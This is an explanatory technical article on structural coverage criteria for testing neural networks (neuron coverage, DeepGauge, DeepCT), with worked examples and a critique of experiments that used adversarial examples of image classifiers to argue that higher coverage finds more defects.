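# Structural coverage criteria for neural networks, and the objection that most value combinations are adversarial

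## What test coverage means for a program and for a neural network

Structural coverage criteria measure how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises the inside of a neural network. Each criterion lists conditions that the tests should produce within the network, such as a positive output from every computing unit, and the coverage score is the share of those conditions that the tests produce. Software testers have long measured coverage of program code, and researchers began to apply the idea to neural networks in 2017. Guo, Tao and colleagues reviewed 89 papers that followed in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). According to their review, this work assumes that tests which explore more of a network's behaviour are more likely to uncover errors. Li, Ma, Xu and Cao disputed this assumption in 2019, arguing that the space these criteria divide up contains a great many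 adversarial inputs and very few inputs that a network would receive in use.

### Coverage of ordinary code

Statement coverage is the share of a program's instructions that run at least once during testing. Branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions that occur at least once. For example, a function that computes postage might start from a price of 5, add 10 if the parcel weighs more than 20 kilograms, and return the total. Its one decision has two outcomes, "over 20" and "not over 20". A single test with a 30-kilogram parcel runs every instruction, so statement coverage is 100%, but branch coverage is only 50%. A second test with a 3-kilogram parcel raises branch coverage to 100%.

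The two branches divide all possible parcels into two groups, and the program performs the same steps for every parcel within a group. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the general rationale for coverage. A criterion splits the input space into subspaces and links each one to an approximate internal state of the program. Tests drawn from different subspaces are then more likely to reach varied states, and so reveal varied defects, than the same number of tests drawn from one. The benefit is greatest when a group is tiny. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that misbehaves only when its input is the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. If inputs are 32-bit numbers, that is one value in about four billion, and random testing will almost certainly miss it. A branch coverage report would at least show the tester that one branch had never run.

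This reasoning assumes that the groups are uniform, and they may not be. Suppose the surcharge should have applied from exactly 20 kilograms upwards. The code is then wrong at exactly 20 kilograms, but the tests at 3 and 30 kilograms miss the mistake despite achieving full coverage. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) write in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that it is arguable how far coverage ensures correct behaviour, but that high coverage can raise users' confidence in a program. Safety standards use coverage as a minimum requirement. One European standard for space software, which Ma and colleagues cite, requires 100% statement coverage at two of its criticality levels.

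Most coverage scores have the same mathematical form. Let $R$ be the list of things to exercise and $T$ the set of tests:

$$\mathrm{cov}(T)=\frac{|\{r\in R:\ \text{some } x\in T \text{ exercises } r\}|}{|R|}$$

Two properties follow from the word "some". Adding a test can never lower the score, because whatever the earlier tests exercised stays exercised (monotonicity). The order of the tests does not affect the final score, because $T$ is a set. Accuracy, the share of tests that a system gets right, is not monotonic, because one more failed test can lower it. A coverage score does not fall even if a tester adds a thousand pointless inputs.

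Some failures appear only when several conditions hold at once, and branch coverage can miss them because it checks each decision separately. Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impossible. Combinatorial testing is a compromise based on the observation that most failures in ordinary software involve only a few interacting parameters. The tester picks a small number $t$ and covers all $t$-way combinations, meaning every choice of values for every group of $t$ parameters. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018) adds that the method exposes faults efficiently only if the tester has modelled the parameters properly.

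A printer with three settings shows the saving. Paper is A4 or Letter, ink is colour or grey, and printing is single- or double-sided, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete configurations. There are three pairs of settings with four value combinations each, so 12 two-way combinations. Four tests cover them all:

- A4, colour, single-sided
- A4, grey, double-sided
- Letter, colour, double-sided
- Letter, grey, single-sided

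Ten two-valued settings have 1,024 configurations and 180 two-way combinations. Six well-chosen tests can cover all 180 combinations, but they can miss a failure that requires three particular values together. In general, $k$ parameters with $v$ values each have $v^k$ complete configurations and $\binom{k}{t}v^t$ combinations of size $t$.

### From statements to neurons

A neural network is a series of layers made up of neurons, small computing units that each produce one number. A neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum $u$ through an activation function. The result is the neuron output. Most of the networks discussed here use the ReLU (rectified linear unit) as their activation function, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)=\max(0,u)$. In an image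 classifier, the first layer holds the pixel values, the last has one neuron per class, and the layers in between are called hidden layers. The network's prediction is the class with the largest value in the last layer. A training procedure sets the weights and biases from labelled examples, so no programmer writes them.

The code that runs a neural network is a fairly short stretch of arithmetic, and the same arithmetic runs whether the input picture shows a cat or a truck. Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each of fifteen networks, for tasks from digit recognition to malware detection, and measured how many lines of the Python code ran. Line coverage was 100% for every network, and for most of them a single input was enough. Branch coverage does not help, because a network has no explicit branches of the kind a programmer writes. Checking which neurons take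 part in the computation does not help either. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* that every test exercises almost every neuron, and that behaviour changes because the neurons' output values change. A coverage criterion for networks therefore has to count values.

### Natural inputs, adversarial examples and faults

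Guo and colleagues define an inference error as a deviation between a model's output and the expected result for a given input, under a given specification of the task. This definition covers several situations that people debating coverage need to distinguish. A scan of a handwritten 9 from MNIST can illustrate them. MNIST is a public collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of digits, and researchers have tested many coverage criteria on it.

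The unaltered scan is a natural input, meaning the kind of input the network receives in use. If the network labels it as a 1, the scan is a misclassified natural input. Suppose the network labels it correctly, but someone then alters the pixels, by amounts too small for a reader to care about, until the label changes to 4. The altered image is an adversarial example. Sun and colleagues define "too small" by requiring $\|x-x'\|_p\le b$, where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the altered image, and $b$ is a chosen bound. In several of their experiments, the distance is the largest change to any one pixel. They concede that the right $b$ depends on the problem.

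Under this definition, an altered image that is close enough to the original keeps the original's label, so nobody has to label it by hand. Sun and colleagues present the distance rule as a pragmatic compromise because labelling by hand takes a lot of work. The rule also means that the "bugs" they count are adversarial examples and don't include misclassified natural inputs.

A fault is a shared cause behind a group of wrong outputs. Pei and colleagues planted one by training a network on a copy of MNIST in which 30% of the nines were labeled 1. If such a network labels a hundred different nines as ones because of those labels, it has produced a hundred wrong outputs from one fault. The same researchers warn that a tester can produce many failing images with one root cause by making tiny changes to a single failing image, so a high count of failures may reflect few faults.

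An image of the same size filled with random grey values shows no digit, so it has no correct label for the network to miss. It is also not a slight alteration of a correctly classified scan, so it belongs to none of the classes above. The network still computes an output for every neuron when it receives this noise, and by monotonicity, adding the noise to a test set can raise a coverage score but never lower it.

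### Neuron coverage and its weaknesses

Pei and colleagues proposed the first structural criterion for networks in 2017, as part of DeepXplore, a system that searches for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. Their criterion, neuron coverage, lists the neurons themselves. A test set covers a neuron if the neuron's output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one of the tests. With $N$ for the set of neurons and $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ for the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$,

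$$\mathrm{NCov}(T,t)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \exists x\in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n,x)>t\}|}{|N|}$$

The formula in the paper has "for all $x$" instead of "there exists an $x$", but the description of the experiments makes it clear that one input is enough.

A network small enough to work through by hand appears in Sun and colleagues' paper. It has two input values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden layers of three neurons, with every bias set to zero. The sums in the first hidden layer are $4x_1+x_2$, $-2x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the outputs of that layer after the ReLU, the sums in the second are $2a-7b+c$, $3a+6b-5c$ and $-a+4b+9c$. With the threshold at zero and the six hidden neurons as $N$, three inputs give the following:

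| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Outputs, first hidden layer | Outputs, second hidden layer | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.8, 1.2, 0 | 3/6 |
| (0, −1) | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 12, 8 | 5/6 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 8 | 6/6 |

If the tester had run the inputs in reverse order, the running total would have been 4/6, 6/6, 6/6, with the same final score. The last two inputs in the original order would have been enough to reach that score.

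Some evidence suggests that the set of active neurons reflects what an image shows. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of images in a digit classifier with 268 neurons, of which one image activated about 84 on average. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared 45.9. A test set that covers more neurons therefore probably contains more varied images, but it is less certain that it finds more errors. Their paper illustrates the need for coverage with an imaginary classifier that has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red, and that mistakes a clown's red nose for a car. Random photographs would seldom activate both neurons together. Yet neuron coverage does not require them to be active together. An ordinary face and a red car are enough to cover both neurons, so a test set can cover them without including the clown.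 In combinatorial testing this is called one-way coverage, and later criteria such as DeepCT (2018) count combinations.

A more damaging result is that a very small test set can reach almost full coverage. Ben Braiek and Khomh report that Sun and colleagues drew 25 images at random from the MNIST test set and obtained close to 100% neuron coverage of a digit classifier, while missing multiple incorrect behaviours. A score that high is no help in distinguishing a set of 25 images from a set of 10,000. Pei and colleagues obtained much lower coverage with ten random inputs, never more than about 33% of any network, but much of the difference is probably due to the threshold. They used a threshold of 0.75 in that experiment, whereas Sun and colleagues' version of the criterion counts a neuron as covered if it is active at all. Usman and colleagues later measured the coverage of the standard test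 sets at several thresholds. For LeNet-1, a very small digit classifier, coverage fell from 100% at a threshold of 0 to 23.8% at 0.75. For ResNet20, a deeper network that classifies small colour photographs, it was still 99.2% at 0.5 but dropped to 14.0% at 0.75.

A stricter threshold stops the score from saturating, but the score then depends on a number that means something different for each neuron. Ma and colleagues found that the outputs of different neurons are distributed quite differently, some with a large mean and little spread, others the reverse. If a neuron's outputs are always small and the threshold is slightly too high, practically no test will activate it. In the toy network, as long as both inputs stay between −1 and 1, the second and third neurons of the first hidden layer can never exceed 2, while the middle neuron of the next layer reaches 12. With a threshold of 2.5,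 no test set could score 100%.

Because the scale of outputs differs between layers, Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's outputs for each input so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1. Ma and colleagues object that the same rescaled value can then represent different original outputs for different inputs. In the table above, the middle neuron of the second hidden layer outputs 1.2 for the first input and 12 for the second. It has the largest output in its layer both times, so both values become 1. When Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to the ordinary test images, neuron coverage hardly changed at any of the four thresholds they tried. Their own criteria, DeepGauge, replace the single threshold with a separate range for each neuron, taken from its outputs on the training data.

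## DeepGauge: criteria based on output ranges and most active neurons

Three of DeepGauge's five criteria compare each neuron's output with the range it produced on the training data. The other two record which neurons in each layer have the largest outputs. Ma and colleagues tried all five on image classifiers in 2018 and concluded that a test set with higher coverage is potentially more likely to detect a network's defects, but their results support this conclusion less well than they first appear to.

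### Output ranges from the training data

Before testing, the tester runs the training data through the network and records the smallest and largest output of each neuron $n$, written $\mathrm{low}_n$ and $\mathrm{high}_n$. The interval $[\mathrm{low}_n,\mathrm{high}_n]$ is the neuron's major function region, and everything below $\mathrm{low}_n$ or above $\mathrm{high}_n$ is its corner-case region. Training determines most of what a network does, so Ma and colleagues expect inputs that resemble the training data to seldom produce outputs outside the interval. They use the two end points to approximate the full distribution of each neuron's outputs, which would take too much computation to obtain accurately for a network of practical size.

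The approximation ignores gaps inside the interval. Suppose a neuron outputs about 10 for every training image of a 7 and about 0 for every other digit. An output of 5 then falls in the major function region, although no training image produced it. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) argues that corner cases should instead be outputs in regions where training outputs are sparse. Each end point of the interval also depends on a single extreme value, so one unusual training image can raise $\mathrm{high}_n$ and shrink the corner-case region.

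Ma and colleagues apply the same two terms to a network as a whole. For a given input, a network is in its major function region if every neuron's output stays within its range, and in its corner-case region otherwise. ResNet-50, the largest network in their experiment, has 94,059 neurons, so an input can count as a corner case for it even when 94,058 of them stay within the ranges seen in training.

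### The five definitions

As before, $T$ is the test set, $N$ the set of neurons, and $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$.

*k-multisection neuron coverage* measures how thoroughly the tests fill the major function regions. The tester divides each interval $[\mathrm{low}_n,\mathrm{high}_n]$ into $k$ sections of equal width, $S^n_1,\dots,S^n_k$, and counts the sections that at least one test reaches:

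$$\mathrm{KMNCov}(T,k)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}|\{S^n_i:\ \exists x\in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n,x)\in S^n_i\}|}{k\,|N|}$$

One input reaches at most one section of each neuron, so a test set $T$ with fewer than $k$ inputs cannot score more than $|T|/k$. The score also depends heavily on $k$. Usman and colleagues found that the standard MNIST test set scored 90.7% on LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, with 10 sections but 59.1% with 1,000. On their own copy of LeNet-5, Ma and colleagues got 68.5% with 1,000 sections and 37.2% with 10,000. The criterion is also fairly slow to compute. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) reports that it took 8.4 minutes on average for 1,000 inputs, about twice as long as any of the other four structural criteria timed.

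*Neuron boundary coverage* measures how many corner-case regions the tests reach. Let $U(T)$ be the set of neurons that at least one test pushes above $\mathrm{high}_n$, and $D(T)$ the set of neurons that at least one test pushes below $\mathrm{low}_n$. Each neuron has an upper and a lower region, so the total is $2|N|$:

$$\mathrm{NBCov}(T)=\frac{|U(T)|+|D(T)|}{2\,|N|}$$

*Strong neuron activation coverage* keeps only the upper regions:

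$$\mathrm{SNACov}(T)=\frac{|U(T)|}{|N|}$$

Ma and colleagues single out the upper side because some research on interpreting networks suggests that unusually active neurons carry useful information. The ReLU activation function gives a second reason to treat the two sides separately, because its output is never negative. If a ReLU neuron was at zero for any training image, no test can push it below its training minimum. If that holds for every neuron in a network, boundary coverage is always half of strong activation coverage, so it can't exceed 50%. Usman and colleagues report 0.58% boundary coverage and 1.16% strong activation coverage for LeNet-5, which fits this case and means that no test image took any neuron below its training minimum.

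The last two criteria work layer by layer and ignore the training ranges. Let $\mathrm{top}_k(x,i)$ be the $k$ neurons with the largest outputs in layer $i$ for input $x$, and let the network have $l$ layers. *Top-k neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that are among the $k$ most active in their layer for at least one test:

$$\mathrm{TKNCov}(T,k)=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{x\in T}\bigcup_{1\le i\le l}\mathrm{top}_k(x,i)\right|}{|N|}$$

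*Top-k neuron patterns* counts the different line-ups of leading neurons across all the layers:

$$\mathrm{TKNPat}(T,k)=|\{(\mathrm{top}_k(x,1),\dots,\mathrm{top}_k(x,l)):\ x\in T\}|$$

This last measure is a count rather than a proportion. Each entry in a pattern is a set, so the order of the $k$ most active neurons does not matter.

Ma and colleagues reason that neurons in one layer often play similar roles and that the most active ones indicate what the layer mainly does. However, neurons are ranked by raw output, so a neuron whose outputs are always small may never enter the top $k$ of its layer, just as it may never pass the fixed threshold of neuron coverage.

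### All five on a four-neuron network

Suppose a hypothetical network has two layers of two neurons each, and there are three test inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The training data have already determined each neuron's output range.

| Neuron | Layer | Range in training | Output for $a$ | Output for $b$ | Output for $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n_1$ | 1 | 0 to 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| $n_2$ | 1 | 0 to 8 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
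| $n_3$ | 2 | 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| $n_4$ | 2 | 0 to 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

With $k=4$, each neuron's range has four sections, which makes 16 in all. The sections of $n_2$ are 2 wide, and the other neurons' sections are 1 wide. Input $a$ reaches the first section of $n_1$ and the second section of each of the other three neurons. Input $b$ reaches four new sections: the fourth of $n_1$, the first of $n_2$, the fourth of $n_3$ and the third of $n_4$. Input $c$ adds nothing, because its output for $n_2$ is in the section that $a$ reached and its other three outputs are out of range. Four-section coverage is therefore 8/16, or 50%.

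Only $c$ produces corner cases. It pushes $n_1$ and $n_4$ above their maxima and $n_3$ below its minimum, so neuron boundary coverage is 3/8 (37.5%) and strong neuron activation coverage is 2/4 (50%). If all four neurons use the ReLU, only $n_3$ has a lower region that a test can reach, so boundary coverage cannot exceed 5/8.

For the layer criteria with $k=1$, the most active neurons in each layer are $n_2$ and $n_3$ for input $a$, $n_1$ and $n_3$ for input $b$, and $n_1$ and $n_4$ for input $c$. Every neuron is the most active in its layer at least once, so top-1 neuron coverage is 100%, and $a$ and $c$ alone would have been enough to reach it. The inputs produce three of the four possible top-1 patterns. These results also depend on the choice of $k$. With $k=2$, every neuron is always in the top two of its layer, so a single input gives 100% coverage and the pattern count stays at 1 for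 any number of inputs.

Now suppose that $a$ and $b$ exchanged their outputs for $n_2$. The network would be in two new internal states, but the first three scores would not change, because they are computed one neuron at a time. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this objection with a plot of two neurons' outputs. They note that rotating the cloud of points for one digit by 90 degrees might hardly change the score, even though the network would be processing that digit quite differently.

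### The 2018 experiment

Ma and colleagues tested three versions of LeNet, with 52, 148 and 268 neurons, on MNIST digits. They also tested VGG-19, with 16,168 neurons, and ResNet-50, with 94,059, on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. For the LeNet networks, they took each neuron's output range from the 60,000 training images and measured the coverage achieved by the 10,000 standard test images.

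Next they used four methods of attack to generate adversarial examples from the test images:

- FGSM (fast gradient sign method) computes how each pixel affects the loss $J$, a measure of how wrong the prediction is, and takes one step that increases it: $x^*=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$.
- BIM (basic iterative method) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and keeps the result close to the original image.
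- JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map attack) picks a particular wrong class and changes the image until the network prefers that class.
- CW (Carlini and Wagner's attack) solves an optimisation problem that balances a small change to the image against a wrong prediction.

Each attack produced 10,000 images for each digit classifier. Ma and colleagues added each set to the original test images and measured the coverage of the resulting 20,000. On ImageNet they used a random sample of 5,000 test photographs, which became 10,000 with the adversarial examples. They could not get JSMA to run on ImageNet. The five criteria had 14 parameter settings in total, so the experiment produced 210 measurements on MNIST and 112 on ImageNet.

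Coverage generally rose when they added adversarial examples. The results for LeNet-4, the version with 148 neurons, are typical:

| Criterion | Original test set | With FGSM | With BIM | With JSMA | With CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-multisection coverage | 39.7% | 49.7% | 50.2% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 9.1% | 12.2% | 13.9% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 13.5% | 16.2% | 18.9% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
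| Top-1 neuron coverage | 62.2% | 63.5% | 64.9% | 66.2% | 64.9% |
| Top-1 patterns | 787 | 1,210 | 1,140 | 1,395 | 1,389 |
| Top-3 patterns | 9,301 | 18,515 | 18,491 | 18,356 | 18,194 |

Of the 148 neurons, the original images drove 20 above their training maximum and 7 below their training minimum. With the JSMA examples, the number above the maximum rose to 41 and the number below the minimum stayed at 7, so the whole increase in boundary coverage came from neurons exceeding their maximum.

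Most of these neurons went only slightly outside their ranges. Ma and colleagues repeated the measurement with each upper limit raised by one standard deviation of the neuron's training outputs. On LeNet-4, strong activation coverage then fell to 0.7% (one neuron) for the original images and 2.0% (three neurons) with JSMA. On VGG-19, neurons went further outside their ranges. FGSM increased strong activation coverage there from 4.6% to 10.5% with the ordinary limits and from 2.1% to 6.3% with the higher ones. With the ordinary limits, corner-case coverage rose most steeply on ImageNet, where BIM increased ResNet-50's coverage from 4.7% to 13.1%.

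Top-k neuron coverage changed least. On LeNet-1, top-3 coverage was 92.3% for the original images and stayed there after each of the four attacks, so 10,000 further images did not bring any new neuron into the top three of its layer. Usman and colleagues later found that LeNet-5 reaches its maximum on this criterion with about a tenth of the MNIST test set, whereas multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage keep rising gradually as images are added. *DeepGini* (2019), a paper on deciding which tests to examine first, similarly reports that for some structural criteria, 1% to 5% of the tests achieve the highest coverage that the full set can reach.

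### From higher coverage to more defects

Ma and colleagues argue that adversarial examples expose defects and that adding them to a test set raises coverage. They infer that raising coverage could "to some extent enhance the fault detection ability" of a test set. They also caution that higher coverage does not necessarily reveal new defects, either in ordinary software testing or under their criteria. The "defects" in this argument are adversarial examples. They do not separately consider misclassified natural inputs, although the original test sets contain some.

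The main weakness of the experiment is that every enlarged test set had twice as many inputs as the set it was compared with. A coverage score cannot fall when inputs are added, and part of the rise would have occurred with any new images. The experiment had no control that added equally many natural inputs, so we can't tell how large that part is. The problem is clearest for multisection coverage on ImageNet, where the original 5,000 photographs could reach at most half of the 10,000 sections, a score of 50%, while the enlarged sets could reach 100%.

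Chen and colleagues ran the missing comparison in 2020, for one criterion and one network, ResNet-20, using photographs from CIFAR-10. An initial set of 5,000 test photographs gave a multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples made with CW raised it to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 ordinary test photographs instead raised it to 64.50%. At least in this case, the ordinary photographs raised coverage slightly more than the adversarial examples did, and the rise did not indicate whether the network failed on the added inputs.

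Simple probability gives an idea of what a control would have found in the original experiment. A second batch of 10,000 natural images from the same source would cover as much on average as the first, so the two batches together could cover at most twice as much on average as one. In the table for LeNet-4, only one result more than doubles, rising from 20 to 41 neurons with JSMA. Extra inputs alone could therefore in principle account for nearly everything in that table, but they could not easily account for the result on ResNet-50, where BIM almost tripled strong activation coverage.

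Strong activation coverage can be estimated more precisely. If training and test images come from the same source, and the network responds to both in the same way, a neuron's largest output is equally likely to come from any of the 70,000 images. The chance that it comes from one of the 10,000 test images is 14.3%, which is also the expected coverage for an ordinary test set. Ma and colleagues measured 13.5% on LeNet-4 and 14.9% on LeNet-5. With 20,000 natural test images, the expected coverage would be 20,000/80,000, or 25%. Coverage with FGSM, BIM and CW was below that on both networks, and coverage with JSMA was 27.7% on one and 23.5% on the other.

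This estimate does not fit LeNet-1, where the original test images scored 38.5%, and it would predict well under 1% for the ImageNet networks if their ranges came from all 1.4 million training images. Usman and colleagues measured only 1.16% on their LeNet-5 with the same split of MNIST, so the score evidently depends on details of the trained network or of the measurement. Where the estimate does fit, an output outside a neuron's training range does not indicate an unusual input.

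Other experiments show that adversarial examples can raise corner-case coverage for reasons other than their number. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) compares the effect of adversarial examples with that of images carrying random noise, which the networks still classified correctly 97.4% of the time on average. On LeNet-4, the noisy images left strong activation coverage at 12.3%, while FGSM raised it to 65.4% and BIM to 69.7%. Multisection coverage, however, rose more with noise (from 69.2% to 72.6%) than with CW (to 70.5%). The noisy images were altered copies of digits already in the test set, which makes them a weaker control than new digits, but noise still cannot explain the increase in strong activation coverage with FGSM.

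Usman and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the size of the test set fixed. They replaced up to 100 of 1,000 MNIST test images with FGSM examples made with the largest of five perturbation sizes. Multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage rose as the share of adversarial examples grew. In the set with 100 adversarial examples, an average of about 69 images pushed the same neuron out of its range. With no adversarial examples, an average of less than one image reached the most frequently reached corner case.

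These responses seem to depend on how far an attack disturbs the network. Chen and colleagues point out that FGSM does not minimise its changes, so the examples it produces can lie far from natural inputs and easily reach corner-case regions. A different attack strength may also explain why FGSM raised strong activation coverage on LeNet-4 to only 16.2% in Ma and colleagues' experiment but to 65.4% in the 2020 one. CW keeps its changes small, and its results are harder to reconcile with the inference. Adding 10,000 CW examples left strong activation coverage unchanged on LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, at 13.5% and 14.9%, so a tester who relied on this criterion would have rated the enlarged set no better than the original. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that CW examples are harder to distinguish by coverage, and suggest that the smaller changes disturb the network's internal behaviour less.

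Even a rise in coverage that has nothing to do with test-set size shows only that inputs made to fail can raise coverage. A tester who uses coverage as a guide needs inputs that raise coverage to be likely to fail. None of the five formulas contains the correct label or the network's prediction, and an input can push a neuron past its training maximum while the network classifies it correctly. Chen and colleagues, among others, later compared coverage with failure rates in test sets of equal size. In 2025, Guo and colleagues still listed the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

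### When the pattern count becomes an input count

Another problem with top-k neuron patterns is that nearly every input can produce its own. The 5,000 original ImageNet photographs produced 4,999 patterns on both VGG-19 and ResNet-50, whether $k$ was 1, 2 or 3. A duplicate photograph in the sample would explain the missing pattern. Adding the BIM examples brought the set to 10,000 images, which produced 9,998 patterns on ResNet-50. With $k=3$, LeNet-5 also came close to one pattern per image, producing 9,684 from the 10,000 original digits and 19,361 from the 20,000 images in the set with FGSM examples.

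The cause is the number of possible patterns. A layer with $m$ neurons has $\binom{m}{k}$ possible sets of $k$ most active neurons, and the total number of patterns is the product over all layers. ResNet-50 has 176 layers. If only two neurons in each layer could ever be the most active, independently of the other layers, there would already be $2^{176}$ patterns, or about $10^{53}$, so two different photographs will hardly ever share one. Ma and colleagues also link the high counts on ImageNet to the large numbers of neurons and layers.

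With few layers and a small $k$, the number of patterns stays far below the number of inputs. LeNet-1 produced only 76 top-1 patterns from 10,000 digits, and 77 after FGSM images doubled the set. Raising $k$ to 3 gave 3,716 patterns for the original digits and 6,069 with the FGSM images included. The tester must choose $k$ to suit the network, but on the two ImageNet networks even the smallest possible $k$ was too large to group the original photographs. Yuan and colleagues also observe that the computation per update does not stay constant, so counting patterns becomes slower as the test set grows.

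Ma and colleagues conclude from their pattern counts that tests covering more top-k patterns are more likely to find defects. But when nearly every input has its own pattern, adding almost any new photograph raises the count, even if the network classifies it correctly.

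## DeepCT and other criteria over combinations of neurons

DeepCT is a family of coverage criteria that apply combinatorial testing to neurons. Each criterion is based on the combinations of on/off values that small groups of neurons in one layer can take. A test set scores higher if it produces more of these value combinations. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the criteria, and *DeepCT* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2019) is a revised version. The work shares several authors with DeepGauge.

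Neurons in the same layer are not connected, but each neuron in the next layer sums their weighted outputs, so its output depends on their combination. Suppose that neurons $p$ and $q$ each output either 0 or 1.5, and that a neuron $r$ in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2-p-q)$. If one test activates only $p$ and another activates only $q$, $r$ outputs 0.5 in both cases, so the two tests activate all three neurons and neuron coverage is 100%. An input that activates both $p$ and $q$ would lower the sum in $r$ to −1 and switch $r$ off, but neuron coverage does not require such an input, as in the example of the clown's red nose.

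Ma and colleagues examine these interactions one layer at a time because layers represent different features, from edges and corners in early layers to parts of objects in later ones. They compare this to a computed tomography scan, which images a body slice by slice.

### Sparse coverage, dense coverage and completeness

DeepCT treats each neuron as on (1) if its output is above zero and off (0) otherwise. A neuron-activation configuration gives a state for each neuron in a group, such as (1, 0) for a pair. A group of $t$ neurons has $2^t$ configurations, and a test set covers a configuration if at least one test puts every neuron in the group into its specified state.

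Let $\Theta_t$ be the set of all groups of $t$ neurons in a layer, and let $C(\theta,T)$ be the set of configurations of the group $\theta$ that the test set $T$ covers. *t-way sparse coverage* is the share of groups for which $T$ covers every configuration:

$$\mathrm{Sparse}_t(T)=\frac{|\{\theta\in\Theta_t:\ |C(\theta,T)|=2^t\}|}{|\Theta_t|}$$

*t-way dense coverage* also gives credit for groups that the tests cover only in part:

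$$\mathrm{Dense}_t(T)=\frac{\sum_{\theta\in\Theta_t}|C(\theta,T)|}{2^t\,|\Theta_t|}$$

*(p,t)-completeness* is the share of groups for which $T$ covers at least a proportion $p$ of the configurations. When $p=1$, it equals sparse coverage.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a layer of four neurons and four tests:

| Test | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | $n_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
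| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_4$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The layer has six pairs of neurons. Neurons $n_1$ and $n_3$ are always in the same state, as are $n_2$ and $n_4$, so each of these two pairs takes only the configurations (0, 0) and (1, 1). The other four pairs take all four configurations. Two-way sparse coverage is therefore 4/6 (given as 66.6% in the paper), and two-way dense coverage is 20/24, or 83.3%. Every pair takes at least half of its configurations, so (0.5,2)-completeness is 100%. Neuron coverage would be 100% with $x_4$ alone.

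A larger $t$ makes the criteria stricter. Each group of three neurons has eight configurations, and four tests can produce at most four of them. Three-way sparse coverage in this example is therefore zero, and three-way dense coverage is 50%.

Full coverage may also be impossible. In the toy network that illustrated neuron coverage, the three inputs that scored 100% put the first hidden layer into the states (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which gives 67% two-way dense coverage and 0% sparse coverage. Adding the inputs (1, −1), (−1, 0) and (−2, −1) raises both to 100%. But no test set can reach 100% three-way coverage of this layer, because no input activates all three neurons. The second is on only if $x_2<0$ and the third only if $x_2>x_1$, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ must both be negative for both neurons to be on. The sum in the first neuron, $4x_1+x_2$, is then negative too, so that neuron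 is off. A tester can't tell from a score below 100% whether the missing configurations are impossible or just untested.

### How the number of combinations grows

A layer of 64 neurons has $\binom{64}{2}=2{,}016$ pairs, each with four configurations, for a total of 8,064 pair configurations. It has 333,312 three-way configurations and about 10.2 million four-way configurations. It has $2^{64}$, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$, full configurations, which fix the state of every neuron in the layer. Restricting the criterion to pairs leaves few enough configurations to work through for a layer of this size, but a layer of 4,096 neurons has about 33.5 million pair configurations.

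If a tester could set the 64 neurons directly, like the printer's settings, ten tests would be enough to cover all 8,064 pair configurations. But the tester can only choose the network's input, and has to search for one that produces the desired states.

### Generating a test for each missing combination

DeepCT includes a procedure for this search. It starts from seeds, which in the experiment are natural images that the network classifies correctly, and works through the hidden layers in order:

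1. Take one seed and begin with the first hidden layer.
2. List the configurations in that layer that the tests made so far from this seed do not cover. These are the targets.
3. Pick a target at random and search for an altered copy of the seed that produces it.
4. Run the altered image through the network, remove every target that it reaches from the list, and record whether the network's label has changed.
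5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no targets remain or time runs out, then go on to the next layer. After the last layer, take the next seed.

One altered image may reach several targets, or none. In the 2018 version, the procedure drops each target after one attempt, even if the attempt fails. The published version keeps a failed target on the list and uses a time limit to end the loop.

For step 3, Ma and colleagues borrow a method from Sun and colleagues that uses linear programming, which minimises a quantity subject to linear constraints. A ReLU network becomes linear once the state of every neuron is fixed, because each ReLU then either keeps its sum or outputs zero. The required states become inequalities ($u\ge 0$ for on, $u<0$ for off), and a solver looks for the input $x'$ that satisfies them and minimises $\|x'-x\|_\infty$, the largest change to any pixel of the seed $x$.

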